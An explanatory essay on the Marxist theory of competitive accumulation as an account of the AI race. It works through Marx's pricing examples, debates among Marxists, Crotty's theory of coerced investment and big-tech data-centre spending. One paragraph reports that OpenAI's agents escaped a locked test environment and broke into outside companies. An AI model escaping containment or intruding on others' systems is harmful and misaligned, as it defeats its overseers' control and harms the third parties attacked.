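# Competitive accumulation as a Marxist explanation of the AI race

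## The claim and the terms it uses

Competitive accumulation is a Marxist name for growth that rivalry forces on a firm. In this view, a firm in a competitive market has to keep investing its profits in more and better equipment, because its rivals are doing the same and will take its customers if it stops. The idea goes back to Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and critic of political economy who wrote *Capital*. In 2025 and 2026, several Marxist writers applied it to artificial intelligence, particularly the AI race, in which developers speed up and become somewhat less cautious because rivals may get ahead.

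Marxists who explain the AI race by competitive accumulation claim that the companies building the most powerful AI models race because each must keep growing and improving or lose its place. On this view, what the people in charge want matters much less, because more careful replacements would soon make much the same decisions or find their companies had fallen out of the race. Adam Booth (2025), a Marxist writer, blames "the logic of capitalist competition" for the sums that the big technology companies put into AI. Anne Alexander, in *The AI arms race*, finds the same rivalry at every stage of the industry, from chips to training data, and between states as well as firms.

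People with no interest in Marx have reached a similar view from inside the companies. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition calling for an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that no single company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Marxists go further by tracing this pressure to the way firms survive, by making money in order to make more, and so they expect it to outlast any particular set of executives.

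### What the labs race for

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are separate companies. Google and Meta run their labs inside larger businesses that earn most of their revenue from advertising. A better rival model threatens these two kinds of lab differently, since Google would still have its search engine.

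In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) lists several descriptions of the prize: artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), recursive self-improvement (AI that trains its own more capable successor), talent, the best models, and the best test scores. Outsiders can follow the race through release dates, computing power, staff and money.

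Releases are the easiest to see. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic on 9 November, Google on 10, 12 and 18 November, and OpenAI on 17 November. Anthropic also cut its price per million tokens (fragments of words) from $10 to $8 for those a customer sends and from $50 to $40 for those the customer receives. A Hindi newspaper report, Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counts 44 models in 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 12 of them in the six weeks to 18 November. That total includes small, cheap versions, so it overstates how often the frontier advanced.

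Computing power is the labs' largest cost. In *AI* (2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, against annualised revenues of $81 billion and about $70 billion. Each lab has promised suppliers roughly eleven times its current annual revenue. Unless those contracts run for a very long time, the labs can honour them only if sales keep growing or investors keep paying. Investors have paid so far. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

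Staff are harder to count, but a researcher who leaves for a rival takes a lot of knowledge with them. Each of the four things also helps a lab gain the others. A strong model brings in customers and investors, their money buys computing power, computing power attracts researchers, and the researchers build the next model. A lab that falls behind on one may soon fall behind on the others.

This activity is a race only if each lab moves faster because of the others. Release dates alone cannot establish that, since three companies can release products in the same ten days because their schedules happened to coincide or the technology was ready.

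### Capital, surplus value and two bakeries

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx distinguishes two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn to buy clothes to wear, and the process ends there. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. The merchant starts and ends with money, so the only point of the exchange is the extra £10. The £110 can then be used in the same way, so the process has no built-in end. Capital is money or assets used in this second way. Marxists also use the word for a single firm that uses money or assets like this, which is why they write of competition between "capitals".

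Marx called the extra £10 surplus value and argued that it comes from work. A bakery owner might spend £800 a week on flour, fuel and wear to the oven, and £200 on wages. If the bakery sells 1,000 loaves at £1.20 each, it takes in £1,200. On Marx's account, the £800 passes into the price of the bread unchanged, and the bakers' work adds the other £400. The bakers receive £200 of that in wages. The remaining £200 is surplus value, the value workers produce beyond the value of their wages, and the owner's profit comes out of it.

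The owner can spend that £200 on a holiday, or buy more flour and more hours of work. The second choice is accumulation, which means turning profit back into capital so that the firm grows. In Marx's example, a cotton spinner's £10,000 yields £2,000. The spinner reinvests the £2,000, which yields £400, and then reinvests the £400, which yields £80. The original £10,000 goes on earning as before.

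So far the owner is free to take the holiday. Now there is a second bakery across the road, which also makes loaves for £1 and sells them for £1.20, and the first bakery buys a faster oven. The oven cuts the cost of a loaf to 80p, including the cost of the oven itself. The first owner lowers the price to 95p and wins most of the street's customers. Selling 1,800 loaves a week at 15p profit each brings in £270, up from £200. The second owner can stay at £1.20 and lose customers, match the 95p and lose 5p on every loaf, close, or find the money for the same oven. If she buys the oven and the street eats no more bread than before, each bakery sells 1,000 loaves at 95p and earns £150 a week, £50 less than before they invested.

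Marx called the pressure on the second owner "the coercive laws of competition". She feels it even if she isn't ambitious. Nobody had undercut the first owner when he bought his oven. He bought it either for the £270, a temptation he could have resisted, or because he feared that she would buy one first, which was a threat.

The oven example uses only costs and prices. Readers who think Marx was wrong about where profit comes from, as most economists do, can still accept every step. The claim about AI labs relies mainly on this part of the theory, so refuting Marx's account of value would not by itself refute the claim.

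The bakery story fits the labs only loosely on funding. The second owner pays for her expansion with her own savings or a loan that she must repay from her takings, whereas OpenAI, as Booth notes, relies on venture capital and other outside investment. If a lab expands on investors' money, the pressure to keep up reaches it through investors at least as much as through customers.

### Greed, bubbles and marketing

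Marx thought avarice was a ruling passion in capitalism's early days, and he attributes the same "boundless greed after riches" to the capitalist and the miser. But he explains it differently in each case. The miser's greed is a personal quirk, while the capitalist's is the effect of a social mechanism in which he is only "one of the wheels". In the preface Marx adds that he treats individuals only as "personifications of economic categories", and that his approach is less compatible than any other with holding a person responsible for the relations that shaped him.

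John Ganz makes the same point about present-day bosses in his newsletter, Unpopular Front. He allows that some chief executives may well be bad people, but argues that even a kind one would have to keep up with rivals to save any jobs at all, and that the bankers would object if he gave up on profit. Ganz is writing about firms that buy AI to save on labour, as is a lot of Marxist commentary. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, is about the effects of introducing AI across the whole economy. Ganz does not establish whether the pressure is stronger or weaker for the firms that build the models.

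An AI executive can be both greedy and under competitive pressure, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a more scrupulous successor takes over. If greed drives the race, the successor should slow the lab down and keep it slow, whereas if competition drives it, the successor will either speed up again or see the lab decline.

The claim is also easy to confuse with the view that AI is a bubble, because some people hold both. Booth's article is mostly about the bubble. He cites an estimate by the technology commentator Ed Zitron that seven giant American companies would invest $560 billion in AI infrastructure over 2024 and 2025 and take in $35 billion of AI revenue. Some Marxists attribute the boom to falling profits. Alexander explains their theory that machines replace workers, whose labour Marx considered the only source of new value, so over the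 long run profit shrinks relative to the capital invested. Capital that earns poor returns elsewhere then crowds into whatever looks promising, currently AI.

Either view could be true without the other. Booth's own list of bubbles includes the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, in which buyers chased rising prices without competitors forcing them to buy. Conversely, investment under compulsion can be profitable, as the first oven was for a while. In November 2025 Booth expected OpenAI to take in $13 billion for the year; Parekh's figure a year later is an annual rate of about $70 billion. That growth counts against Booth's picture of feeble demand, though revenue is not profit and the bubble may still burst. It has no bearing on whether the labs are under compulsion. A crash would not settle that question either, because the surviving labs might compete harder or only one might remain.

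Some suspect that talk of AI risk is a sales pitch, since a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. Among the Marxists discussed here, Alexander comes closest to this view. She remarks in a note that investors are easier to excite if they believe these systems "are really robot brains". But she is criticizing the word "intelligence", and her argument about competition does not depend on this point. Brendan Cooney, in *The Dystopian Promise of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, written for a Marxist-Humanist group, begins with fierce competition between firms and then turns directly to prominent researchers' warnings that AI is developing faster than the means of averting disaster.

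A Marxist who thinks the danger is invented can still use competition to explain why the labs spend so much, but not why they are reckless, because there would be no danger to be reckless about. The claim is most troubling if the danger is real and the people building the models know it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios reports that OpenAI paused training of its own model as a result. These events make it hard to believe that the danger is purely invented, because a company is unlikely to choose this kind of publicity.

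### What the claim needs in order to explain anything

The Marxist claim requires competition to threaten labs. Booth mixes this threat with an incentive, writing of companies that competition forces to spend and also of companies hoping for a "winner takes all" position and enormous profits. A lab pursuing a large prize can decide that the prize isn't worth the risk, but a lab that will lose its customers, funding and staff within a year or two if it doesn't keep up has far less choice. A prize supports the Marxist claim only if it is so large that a lab could not survive a rival winning it.

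Competitive pressure also has to reach the people who make decisions. In the bakery, it reaches them through falling sales. In a lab, it might come through a funding round, a resignation, or a contract for computing power that the lab can pay for only with next year's revenue. The pressure also has to work against caution in particular. Competition can reward care as well as speed; a bank choosing a model, for example, may prefer one that has never attacked anybody. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to explain why falling behind hurts a lab more than carelessness does.

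Finally, the claim requires that the labs would behave differently without the pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the pace of competing labs with their pace under a common rule. In its mathematical model, the more labs there are, the more danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. This result depends on assumptions, including that racing labs put half their computing power into research, so it shows how competition could change the labs' behaviour, but not whether it has.

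*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) credits the political scientist Allan Dafoe with the argument that economic and military competition limits large-scale outcomes even if everyone is free, for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. The argument is reasonable, but it also lets a defender of the Marxist claim dismiss any act of restraint as temporary. In August 2026 Siegler thought the frontier looked "sort of paused". By the middle of November the three largest American labs were all releasing flagship models again. A Marxist can read that as competition reasserting itself, but the release dates fit equally well with the labs having stopped to fix specific faults and then gone back to their plans. Better evidence would be a decision that changed because of a rival's move, such as a launch brought forward, a test cut short, or a cautious executive forced to abandon a decision to wait.

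## Marx's argument that competition compels the individual firm

In chapter 12 of *Capital*, Marx works through an example in which one firm's move forces a rival to respond, using an invented trade and prices in old pence (written d, with twelve to the shilling). The chapter is mostly about how employers as a class can get more unpaid work out of a day of fixed length. Marx brings in competition partway through, in two long paragraphs he added to make the rest easier to follow, and later Marxists have relied heavily on those paragraphs.

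### The example in pence

Every factory in the trade makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day and sells them for 12d each. Materials and wear on the tools cost 6d an article, or 72d a day, and wages cost 60d a day. Each owner takes in 144d a day, pays out 132d and keeps 12d. Each article costs him 11d to make.

One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same 12 hours. Marx doesn't specify the method, and in his example it costs nothing to adopt. The owner now spends 144d on materials and the same 60d on wages, a total of 204d, so each article costs him 8.5d. He has twice as many to sell, and Marx assumes that buyers will take the extra ones only at a lower price. At 10d he sells all 24 for 240d and keeps 36d, three times his old profit. Any price above 9d would leave him better off than before.

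His rival still makes 12 articles a day at a cost of 11d each. If he keeps charging 12d, his customers go to the cheaper factory. If he matches the 10d price, he takes in 120d against costs of 132d and loses 12d a day. Marx does not give the rival's accounts, but the loss follows from his figures and illustrates his conclusion that competition "forces his competitors to adopt the new method".

Once every factory has adopted the new method, the price falls to 9d. Each factory then takes in 216d a day, spends 204d and keeps 12d, the same profit as before. A factory still using the old method loses 24d a day.

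| Factory | Articles a day | Cost of each | Price | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any factory at the start | 12 | 11d | 12d | 12d |
| The first to change | 24 | 8.5d | 10d | 36d |
| A rival that has not changed | 12 | 11d | 10d | loss of 12d |
| Any factory once all have changed | 24 | 8.5d | 9d | 12d |

This can happen again. Suppose an owner doubles output to 48 articles, with wages still at 60d. His materials cost 288d and each article costs him 7.25d. If he sells at 8d, he makes 36d a day, and the factories that make 24 articles lose 12d a day, as before. When they catch up, the price settles at 7.5d and every owner again makes 12d a day. But the owners spend more each round to earn the same profit. The 12d was about 9 per cent of the day's costs at the start, 6 per cent after one round and less than 4 per cent after two.

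The rival has other ways to respond. At a price of 10d, he can break even with the old method by cutting wages from 60d to 48d. He can also keep the daily wage the same and lengthen the day. His workers make one article an hour, which brings in 4d after materials, so he breaks even at 15 hours and recovers his old profit at 18. A firm that can't match its rivals' methods can try to make up the difference at its workers' expense, and Marx often has this in mind when he writes about competition elsewhere in the book.

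The new method does not guarantee survival either. If all the factories double their output, they can sell all of it only if buyers take twice as many articles at a price a quarter lower. Buyers may take only as many as before, and then half the factories can supply the whole market and the other half have no customers, even though they use the new method.

### The same squeeze without Marx's theory of value

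Marx gets the 9d price from his theory that labour creates value. In his example a worker adds 6d of value an hour, or 72d a day. The worker makes 24 articles a day, so each contains 3d of new value plus 6d for materials.

As with the two bakeries, the pressure on the rival doesn't depend on this theory. If labour has nothing special to do with prices and owners simply add a customary eleventh to their costs, the price still starts at 12d. After the change, a cost of 8.5d gives a price of about 9.3d. The rival's articles still cost him 11d each, so he loses about 21d a day. The same pressure follows from any theory on which cheaper production eventually lowers the price. Such theories differ on where the price stops falling, but the rival starts losing money well before that point.

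The theory of value adds an explanation of where the first owner's 36d comes from. For Marx, his workers' labour counts for more while it is unusually productive, so they create 96d of new value in a day instead of 72d. They still receive 60d, so they now cover their own pay in 7.5 hours instead of 10 and work the other 4.5 for the owner.

In Marx's theory, owners who make their products cheaper to undersell rivals also bring about a result that none of them intended. If the cheaper products are things that workers buy, such as shirts, employers can eventually pay lower wages without making workers worse off. In one of Marx's illustrations, the cost of keeping a worker for a day drops from 60d to 36d, and the employer's share of the day's 72d rises from 12d to 36d. Marx thought this solved an old puzzle, which he took from the French economist François Quesnay, about why people who care only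 for money work so hard to make their own products cheaper.

### Good will, motives and the need to grow

Chapter 10 of *Capital* is about the length of the working day, which a rival might stretch to 15 or 18 hours. In it, Marx describes employers who knowingly overwork people until their health gives way. He compares them to speculators in a stock-market swindle, who all know that a crash is coming and hope it will hit someone else. But he denies that the outcome depends on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", because competition imposes it on each of them from outside.

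In the pence example, articles sell at 12d at the start. If one owner then decides that 12 hours is too long and cuts the day to 10 at the same daily wage, he sells 10 articles for 120d, pays 60d for materials and 60d in wages, and makes no profit. At nine hours he loses 6d a day. If every factory cut the day to 10 hours, fewer articles would reach the market and the price might rise. At 13.2d, each owner would have his 12d profit back, but an owner who acts alone can't charge that while his competitors charge 12d. Marx therefore expected employers to look after workers' health only when society compelled them, as Parliament did through the Factory Acts.

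The owner's good will also makes some difference in this example. At 11 hours the same owner still makes 6d a day, and he is free to live on that. An owner with comfortable profits can afford some kindness, and Marx allows for this by describing things "as a whole". His claim is about what most owners in a trade will do over the years, so a few decent employers don't refute it.

In chapter 12 Marx adds that the laws of capitalist production enter the owner's mind as "the directing motives of his operations". The factory owner can act on these laws without knowing any economics, because he sees that he could make 36d a day or that he is losing 12d. He will probably describe his motive as ambition or pride in a better product, and he may be sincere.

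This makes Marx's argument harder to test. If competition works through people's own motives, a businessman's claim that nobody forced him is no evidence against the argument. A complaint that his rivals leave him no choice is only weak evidence for it, since that is also a convenient thing to say. It is more useful to look at what happened to the firms that held back.

The argument so far explains why a firm must change its methods, but not why it must grow. The pence example connects the two, although Marx doesn't draw the connection there. The new method costs nothing to adopt, but the owner needs 144d of materials a day to use it, instead of 72d. If 30 days pass between buying the materials and getting paid for the articles, he has to find an extra 2,160d. That is 180 days of profit at the old rate, with nothing taken out to live on. The rival who has been losing 12d a day has no profit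 to save, so he needs existing savings or a lender. Most new methods also need new machines, which the example leaves out.

An owner who wants to be able to respond must therefore put profit aside before a competitor threatens him. In chapter 24 Marx states this as a general rule: competition compels the capitalist "to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". Marx says this is also because the capital needed to run a given kind of business keeps rising as industry develops, so a mill that stays the same size gradually becomes too small.

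In this context, Marx describes the capitalist as "personified capital". Money grows only if somebody makes the decisions that increase it, and Marx calls a person the personification of capital to the extent that he makes them. It doesn't matter much whether he owns the money. A salaried manager who reinvests the profits because the company will otherwise fall behind fits the description as well as a mill-owner does, and perhaps better, since the profits were never his to spend.

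The phrase "to the extent" matters because Marx did not think real capitalists were only this. He calls the owner's decision about how much to spend on himself and how much to reinvest a "deliberate act". He also says that as capitalists get richer they come to see reinvestment as a sacrifice of pleasure, and he describes the conflict with a line from Goethe about two souls in one breast. His evidence is a history of Manchester by a Dr Aikin, published in 1795. The early manufacturers there lived like misers, and a man who offered his guests a pint of foreign wine drew comment from his neighbours. No one in business kept a carriage until 1758. In the last thirty years of the century, Manchester's manufacturers spent freely, and their trade was bigger than ever. Marx also thought some extravagance had become a business necessity, since looking rich made it easier to borrow.

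The Manchester example suggests that competition sets a minimum an owner must reinvest. Beyond that he can do as he likes, and he has more discretion in a more profitable trade. This claim is weaker than Marx's famous slogan in the same chapter, "Accumulate, accumulate! That is Moses and the prophets!", but easier to defend.

### Does competition create the drive or only enforce it?

The first factory owner acted because he preferred 36d to 12d. If all the owners had been content with 12d, nobody would have undersold anyone, and the trade could have carried on unchanged indefinitely. So competition turned one owner's wish for more into a necessity for the others. But it is not obvious that competition gave him that wish, and Marxists have argued about this for decades.

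Marx makes this argument most clearly in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks from 1857 and 1858 that he did not publish. He is discussing Adam Smith's view that profits fall as capital accumulates because more capitals compete, and David Ricardo's reply that competition can even out profits between trades but can't lower the average. Marx largely agrees with Ricardo. He writes that competition "executes the inner laws of capital" and makes them compulsory for each individual capital, but "does not invent them". In his view, anyone who explains those laws simply as results of competition has failed to understand them.

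That remark is about the rate of profit and would be a weak basis for a whole theory, but another notebook of the *Grundrisse* takes the same position in a section on competition itself. Competition is the way in which many capitals "force the inherent determinants of capital upon one another and upon themselves". Marx is arguing there against economists who saw free competition as free individuals pursuing their own interests. He says that competition sets capital free, not individuals.

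Matthew Dimick, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, restates this view for present-day readers in *Marx, Antitrust, and the Logic of Capital*. He argues that Marx starts from the whole economy's tendency to accumulate wealth for its own sake, and that competition is not the foundation of capitalism. He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on Marx. The richest one per cent of Americans own about half of all corporate stock, and their fortunes keep growing across generations, far beyond anything they could spend. Dimick concludes that they want wealth for its own sake, whereas economists usually say that firms maximise profit so that their owners can spend it on a good life. The economists' account may be true of a worker with a pension fund.

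He may be right, but the evidence doesn't fully support his claim. Rich people could also keep accumulating for status, out of habit, or to leave money to their children, and he dismisses the last as a "just-so" story without much argument. The fortunes do show that some people keep accumulating when no rival is threatening them.

Robert Brenner's *Competition and Class* defends his account of the world economy since the Second World War against two fellow Marxists, David McNally and John Bellamy Foster. Brenner, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, starts from the pressure on firms to cut costs as "the condition for their very survival". He argues that this pressure leads to accumulation and innovation, and also to crises, because no firm takes account of the damage that its cheaper goods do to other firms' investments.

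McNally complained that theories like this leave out wage labour and exploitation and fail to build on Marx's categories of value. Brenner replied that McNally had then restated the theory himself, with apparent approval, in terms of prices alone. This is a strong reply if Brenner summarizes McNally fairly.

According to Ellen Meiksins Wood, in *Horizontal Relations* (1999), every critique of Brenner she had seen assumed that a Marxist must begin with the relation between capital and labour rather than the one between rival firms. More than one critic cited Marx's remark that competition merely executes capital's laws, which shows what Marx thought in 1858 but not whether he was right. In her title, Wood calls Brenner's view a "heresy", and much of the quarrel seems to be about who counts as a Marxist.

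Søren Mau's *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (2021) offers a way to hold the two positions together. The title phrase comes from Marx, who applied it to workers. Once people have no land or tools of their own, employers rarely need violence to get them into the factory, because the alternative is hunger. Mau argues that this is a distinct kind of power, which neither violence nor ideology can explain. He extends it to capitalists, who are exposed to one another in the market. He does not think that this exposure can be reduced to workers' dependence on employers, or the reverse.

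This view is attractive because it accounts for how impersonal the pressure is. The German Marx scholar Michael Heinrich, in *Michael Heinrich on Mute Compulsion*, explains mute compulsion as compulsion by economic conditions instead of by persons. In the pence example, even the first owner to cut his price would lose his customers if he went back to charging 12d after the others had copied him.

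The dispute makes little difference for a firm that already has rivals, since on either view an owner who loses 12d a day must respond or close. The two views differ on what would happen without rivals, for example if all the factories merged. If the drive came from competition, the merged firm could stay at 12d an article and keep its methods, but if the drive was there already, its owners would keep looking for ways to make more, although they would face no penalty for being slow.

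Marx doesn't clearly support either side. He held that capital's laws take effect only through competition, and Dimick quotes a passage in which Marx says that without competition "the vital flame of production" would go out. These claims are hard to reconcile with a drive to accumulate that needs no rivals. The most consistent reading is that capitalists always have a reason to accumulate, and that competition makes it urgent. On that reading, a monopolist would still want to grow but could wait.

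### What the mechanism needs

Chapter 12 assumes several conditions that real industries don't always meet. For example, the two factories must sell to the same buyers, and those buyers must be willing to switch. If the rival's customers are loyal, live too far from the other factory, or can't use its articles, he can keep charging 12d.

Some Marxists think that this condition largely ceased to hold once a few giant firms dominated each industry. Foster (1999), in *Is Overcompetition the Problem?*, warned against blaming capitalism's troubles on excessive competition. As Brenner describes the position, large firms can keep newcomers out, collude over prices, and limit investment to protect their existing plant. Economists and Marxists call this monopoly capital. Brenner answers that firms grow large by winning in competition and that their size helps them compete. He thinks the few that remain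 compete no less brutally, through research, new products and strategic moves as well as price.

The pence example supports Brenner insofar as it needs only two factories. But the two owners would also find it fairly easy to agree to keep the price at 12d, which would be much harder with fifty factories. An observer can't tell whether firms are under pressure from how many there are, but can tell from whether one has recently lost customers to another and how it responded.

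The rival must also be able to obtain the new method. If the first owner has a patent or keeps the method secret, the rival loses 12d a day, and his only response is to get more out of his workers. Competition then ruins him without compelling him to innovate. But copying can also be too easy. Suppose the method costs 2,400d to install. The first owner earns 24d a day more than before, so he needs a lead of 100 days to recover his money. If the others copy him after 50 days, he recovers only half. He has to guess in advance how long his lead will last, and if he expects them to copy him overnight, he has no reason to install the method unless he fears that one of them will do so first.

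Brenner describes copying on a large scale in his history of the postwar economy. Japanese and West German manufacturers adopted advanced American technology cheaply, combined it with lower wages, and used it to capture markets between 1965 and 1973 from American firms, which were left with outdated plant. By his figures, the rate of profit in American manufacturing fell by more than 40 per cent in those years.

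The example also assumes that a firm which keeps losing money will fail. How soon it fails depends on its reserves. A rival with savings of 1,200d can last 100 days when the price is 10d and 50 days when it is 9d. A rival with a rich backer can last as long as the backer is willing to cover its losses, and during that time it can ignore the first owner.

The experience of American manufacturers suggests that this condition is the weakest. By Brenner's own account, they mostly stayed in business. Their factories were already paid for, they had suppliers and customers they couldn't easily replace, and their knowledge was useful only in their own industry. In the 1970s, cheap credit and government deficits also kept many high-cost firms going that would otherwise have gone bankrupt. These firms earned so little that they could hardly invest.

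Many high-cost firms went years without either accumulating or failing, which is awkward for the claim that a firm must accumulate or die. This doesn't show that competitive pressure was absent, because their profits had collapsed and the survivors depended on continued lending. Brenner dates the major shake-out of high-cost firms to the 1980s, after the American government turned to tight money and interest rates rose to record levels.

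## Investment made for fear of rivals

Marx's factory owner knew how much his new method would save him before he cut his price, but companies building AI data centres in 2026 spend money years before they find out whether customers will pay for the result. The American economist James Crotty extended Marx's argument to decisions of this kind. *The Intellectual Odyssey of James R. Crotty* (Orhangazi and Dymski, 2023) describes how he combined Marx's ideas with those of the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Crotty thought Marx understood production better, but he valued Keynes for putting money and uncertainty at the centre of economics.

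Crotty set out the theory in *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory* (1993) to explain how American goods-producing industries had invested over the previous fifteen years. He found that firms were investing to survive against rivals, not because they expected a good return, and called this coerced investment.

### Why firms stay, and why they keep spending

Crotty (2000), in *Slow Growth, Destructive Competition, and Low Road Labor Relations*, starts from industries such as steel, aircraft and semiconductors, in which a firm needs an enormous plant before it can sell anything cheaply. He assumes that nobody can assign reliable odds to the future, and that a plant loses much of its value if its owner sells it. He cites a study of the American aerospace industry in which equipment that left the industry fetched only a third of its estimated replacement cost.

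Suppose a company builds a chip plant for $300 million and wants to earn 10 per cent a year on it. The plant makes 10 million chips a year, and each chip costs $1 in materials and wages. The company needs a price of $4, of which $3 provides the return on the plant. If the price drops to $2.50, the company earns $15 million a year over its running costs, half of what it wanted. But selling the plant would raise only $100 million, which would earn $10 million a year elsewhere, so the company stays. Leaving would make it better off only if the price fell below $2. A newcomer that still has its $300 million won't build the same plant unless it expects a price of at least $4.

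This gap protects established firms in good times, because they can threaten any newcomer with a price war, but it traps them in bad times. The survivors of a price war can usually raise prices again, and nobody knows in advance which firms will survive. Crotty argues that a firm may reasonably prefer a chance of surviving to the certain loss from selling up.

A firm that stays has to keep investing, and Crotty says it does so "largely because of, not in spite of" the bad conditions. It needs cheaper methods to match its rivals' prices, and spare capacity to serve the customers it hopes to win. Suppose two companies own chip plants like the one above, and each earns $30 million a year over running costs. A new process costs $50 million to install. If only one company installs it, that company earns $33 million and the other $12 million. If both do, the price falls and each earns $20 million.

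A company that expects its rival not to install the process has no reason to install it either, since an extra $3 million a year is only a 6 per cent return on $50 million. If it expects the rival to install it, the same $50 million lets it earn $20 million a year instead of $12 million, a return of 16 per cent. So both may install the process, knowing that each will earn $10 million a year less than it does now.

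Both companies still care about profit. Each compares investing with not investing, and its rival has made not investing worse. Because neither can be sure what the other intends, a mistaken suspicion is enough to start them both spending.

### Tolerable and destructive rivalry

In the chip example, a company with an idle production line gains from selling one more chip at any price above $1, so it is tempted to cut its price. If every company cuts towards $1, none of them recovers the cost of a plant. Crotty concludes that industries like this last only if their firms restrain themselves to some extent. He calls this restrained competition "corespective", a term he takes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

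Corespective firms still fight over products, technology and advertising, sometimes fiercely, but they avoid price wars and don't build far ahead of demand. They can also control how quickly they adopt new technology, for instance by keeping one generation of machines until it has paid for itself or by skipping a generation. When competition turns destructive, each firm has to buy every generation, because a firm that skips one loses customers to rivals that bought it.

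Crotty's main example of tolerable rivalry is American industry after the Second World War, when three companies dominated car making and demand rose fast enough for all of them to expand. He describes several ways this kind of rivalry can break down. Demand may slow and leave plants idle. New competitors may enter, as Japanese manufacturers did, followed by South Korean and Taiwanese ones. One firm may build enough spare capacity to win a price war, leading the others to overbuild in self-defence. Firms can also become so comfortable that they let their methods age, leaving them vulnerable to a better-equipped outsider. Crotty thinks this happened to the big American steelmakers after the 1960s. Rivalry becomes tolerable again when enough firms have failed or merged.

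He gave most weight to slow demand. In his account, the free-market policies that governments adopted from about 1980 held down wages and public spending, which left many industries with too much capacity and set off the fight for survival.

### A test on American manufacturing

Crotty and another economist, Jonathan Goldstein, tested part of the theory. In their model, managers want their firm to grow but also to be financially safe. Investing makes the firm less safe because it usually has to borrow. Tougher competition normally makes managers more cautious by lowering profits, but if competition threatens the firm's long-term survival, they borrow and invest anyway.

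Crotty and Goldstein (1992), in *The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility and Competitive Regime Shifts*, looked for investment driven by fear of rivals in American manufacturing between 1954 and 1988. They used regression to separate the effects of three factors on quarterly investment, measured as a share of existing plant and equipment. The factors were the profit rate after taxes, interest and dividends; firms' debt relative to shareholders' equity; and imports' share of the American market, which they used as a measure of competition. Because companies take time to react, the regression included past values going back three years for imports, three and a half for profits and seven for debt.

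With profits and debt held constant, a rise of one percentage point in the import share went with a rise of 1.65 points in manufacturers' rate of investment, for example from 12 to 13.65 per cent of their capital a year. Excluding investment that replaced worn-out equipment reduced the estimate to 1.39 points. A rise of one point in the profit rate went with a rise of about one point in the rate of investment. From 1966 onwards, higher debt discouraged investment, and the effect grew as debts rose.

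Crotty and Goldstein then divided the years into three periods, because they expected competition to compel investment only once it had become severe. The estimated effect of imports was too uncertain to distinguish from zero for 1954 to 1969, but it was 1.38 for the 1970s and 1.70 for 1980 to 1988. They concluded that foreign competition had constrained American managers only from 1970 onwards.

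This last conclusion is weak. The estimate for the early period was 1.85, the highest of the three, and failing to rule out zero does not show that there was no effect. The researchers also chose the dividing lines, 1970 and 1980. When they repeated the basic analysis with annual figures, the import effect was 2.15 but no longer statistically significant.

The figure of 1.65 also covers only the direct effect of competition. Imports reduce profits, which lowers investment, and the theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. The authors could not observe managers' motives, and they say their results "cannot provide conclusive support" for the behaviour they describe. Their equation has no separate measure of demand. A boom draws in imports and encourages firms to build at the same time, so some of what looks like fear of foreign rivals may be a response to growing sales. Even so, their equation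 did not predict too little investment for the late 1970s and the 1980s, as other models had.

### The data-centre boom

Four companies are paying for many of the data centres that frontier labs depend on. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets between July and September 2026. That is 84 per cent more than a year earlier and equal to 84 per cent of their spending in all of 2024. The table gives their spending in billions of dollars, with approximate 2025 figures calculated from the growth rates.

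| Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36 | 79 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 24 | 51 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 19 | 35 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 45 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 114 | 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald thinks the total could reach a trillion dollars in 2027. The companies' free cash flow, the cash left over after this spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle also borrowed $218 billion by issuing bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

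Several executives have talked about the risks in terms that Crotty would recognise. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, head of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, according to Heffernan's *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, created "a lot of pressure to push things". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta observed that the builders of railways and fibre-optic networks created something valuable but that many went out of business.

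Others sounded more confident. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI was not a bubble and that he expected good returns. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he worried about the world's plans for computing power but not about his own company's, which he thought would be very profitable. His attitude resembles that of Crotty's firms, which stay in a crowded industry because each hopes to be among the survivors. But an executive who expects his company's investment to be profitable is not, by his own account, investing out of fear.

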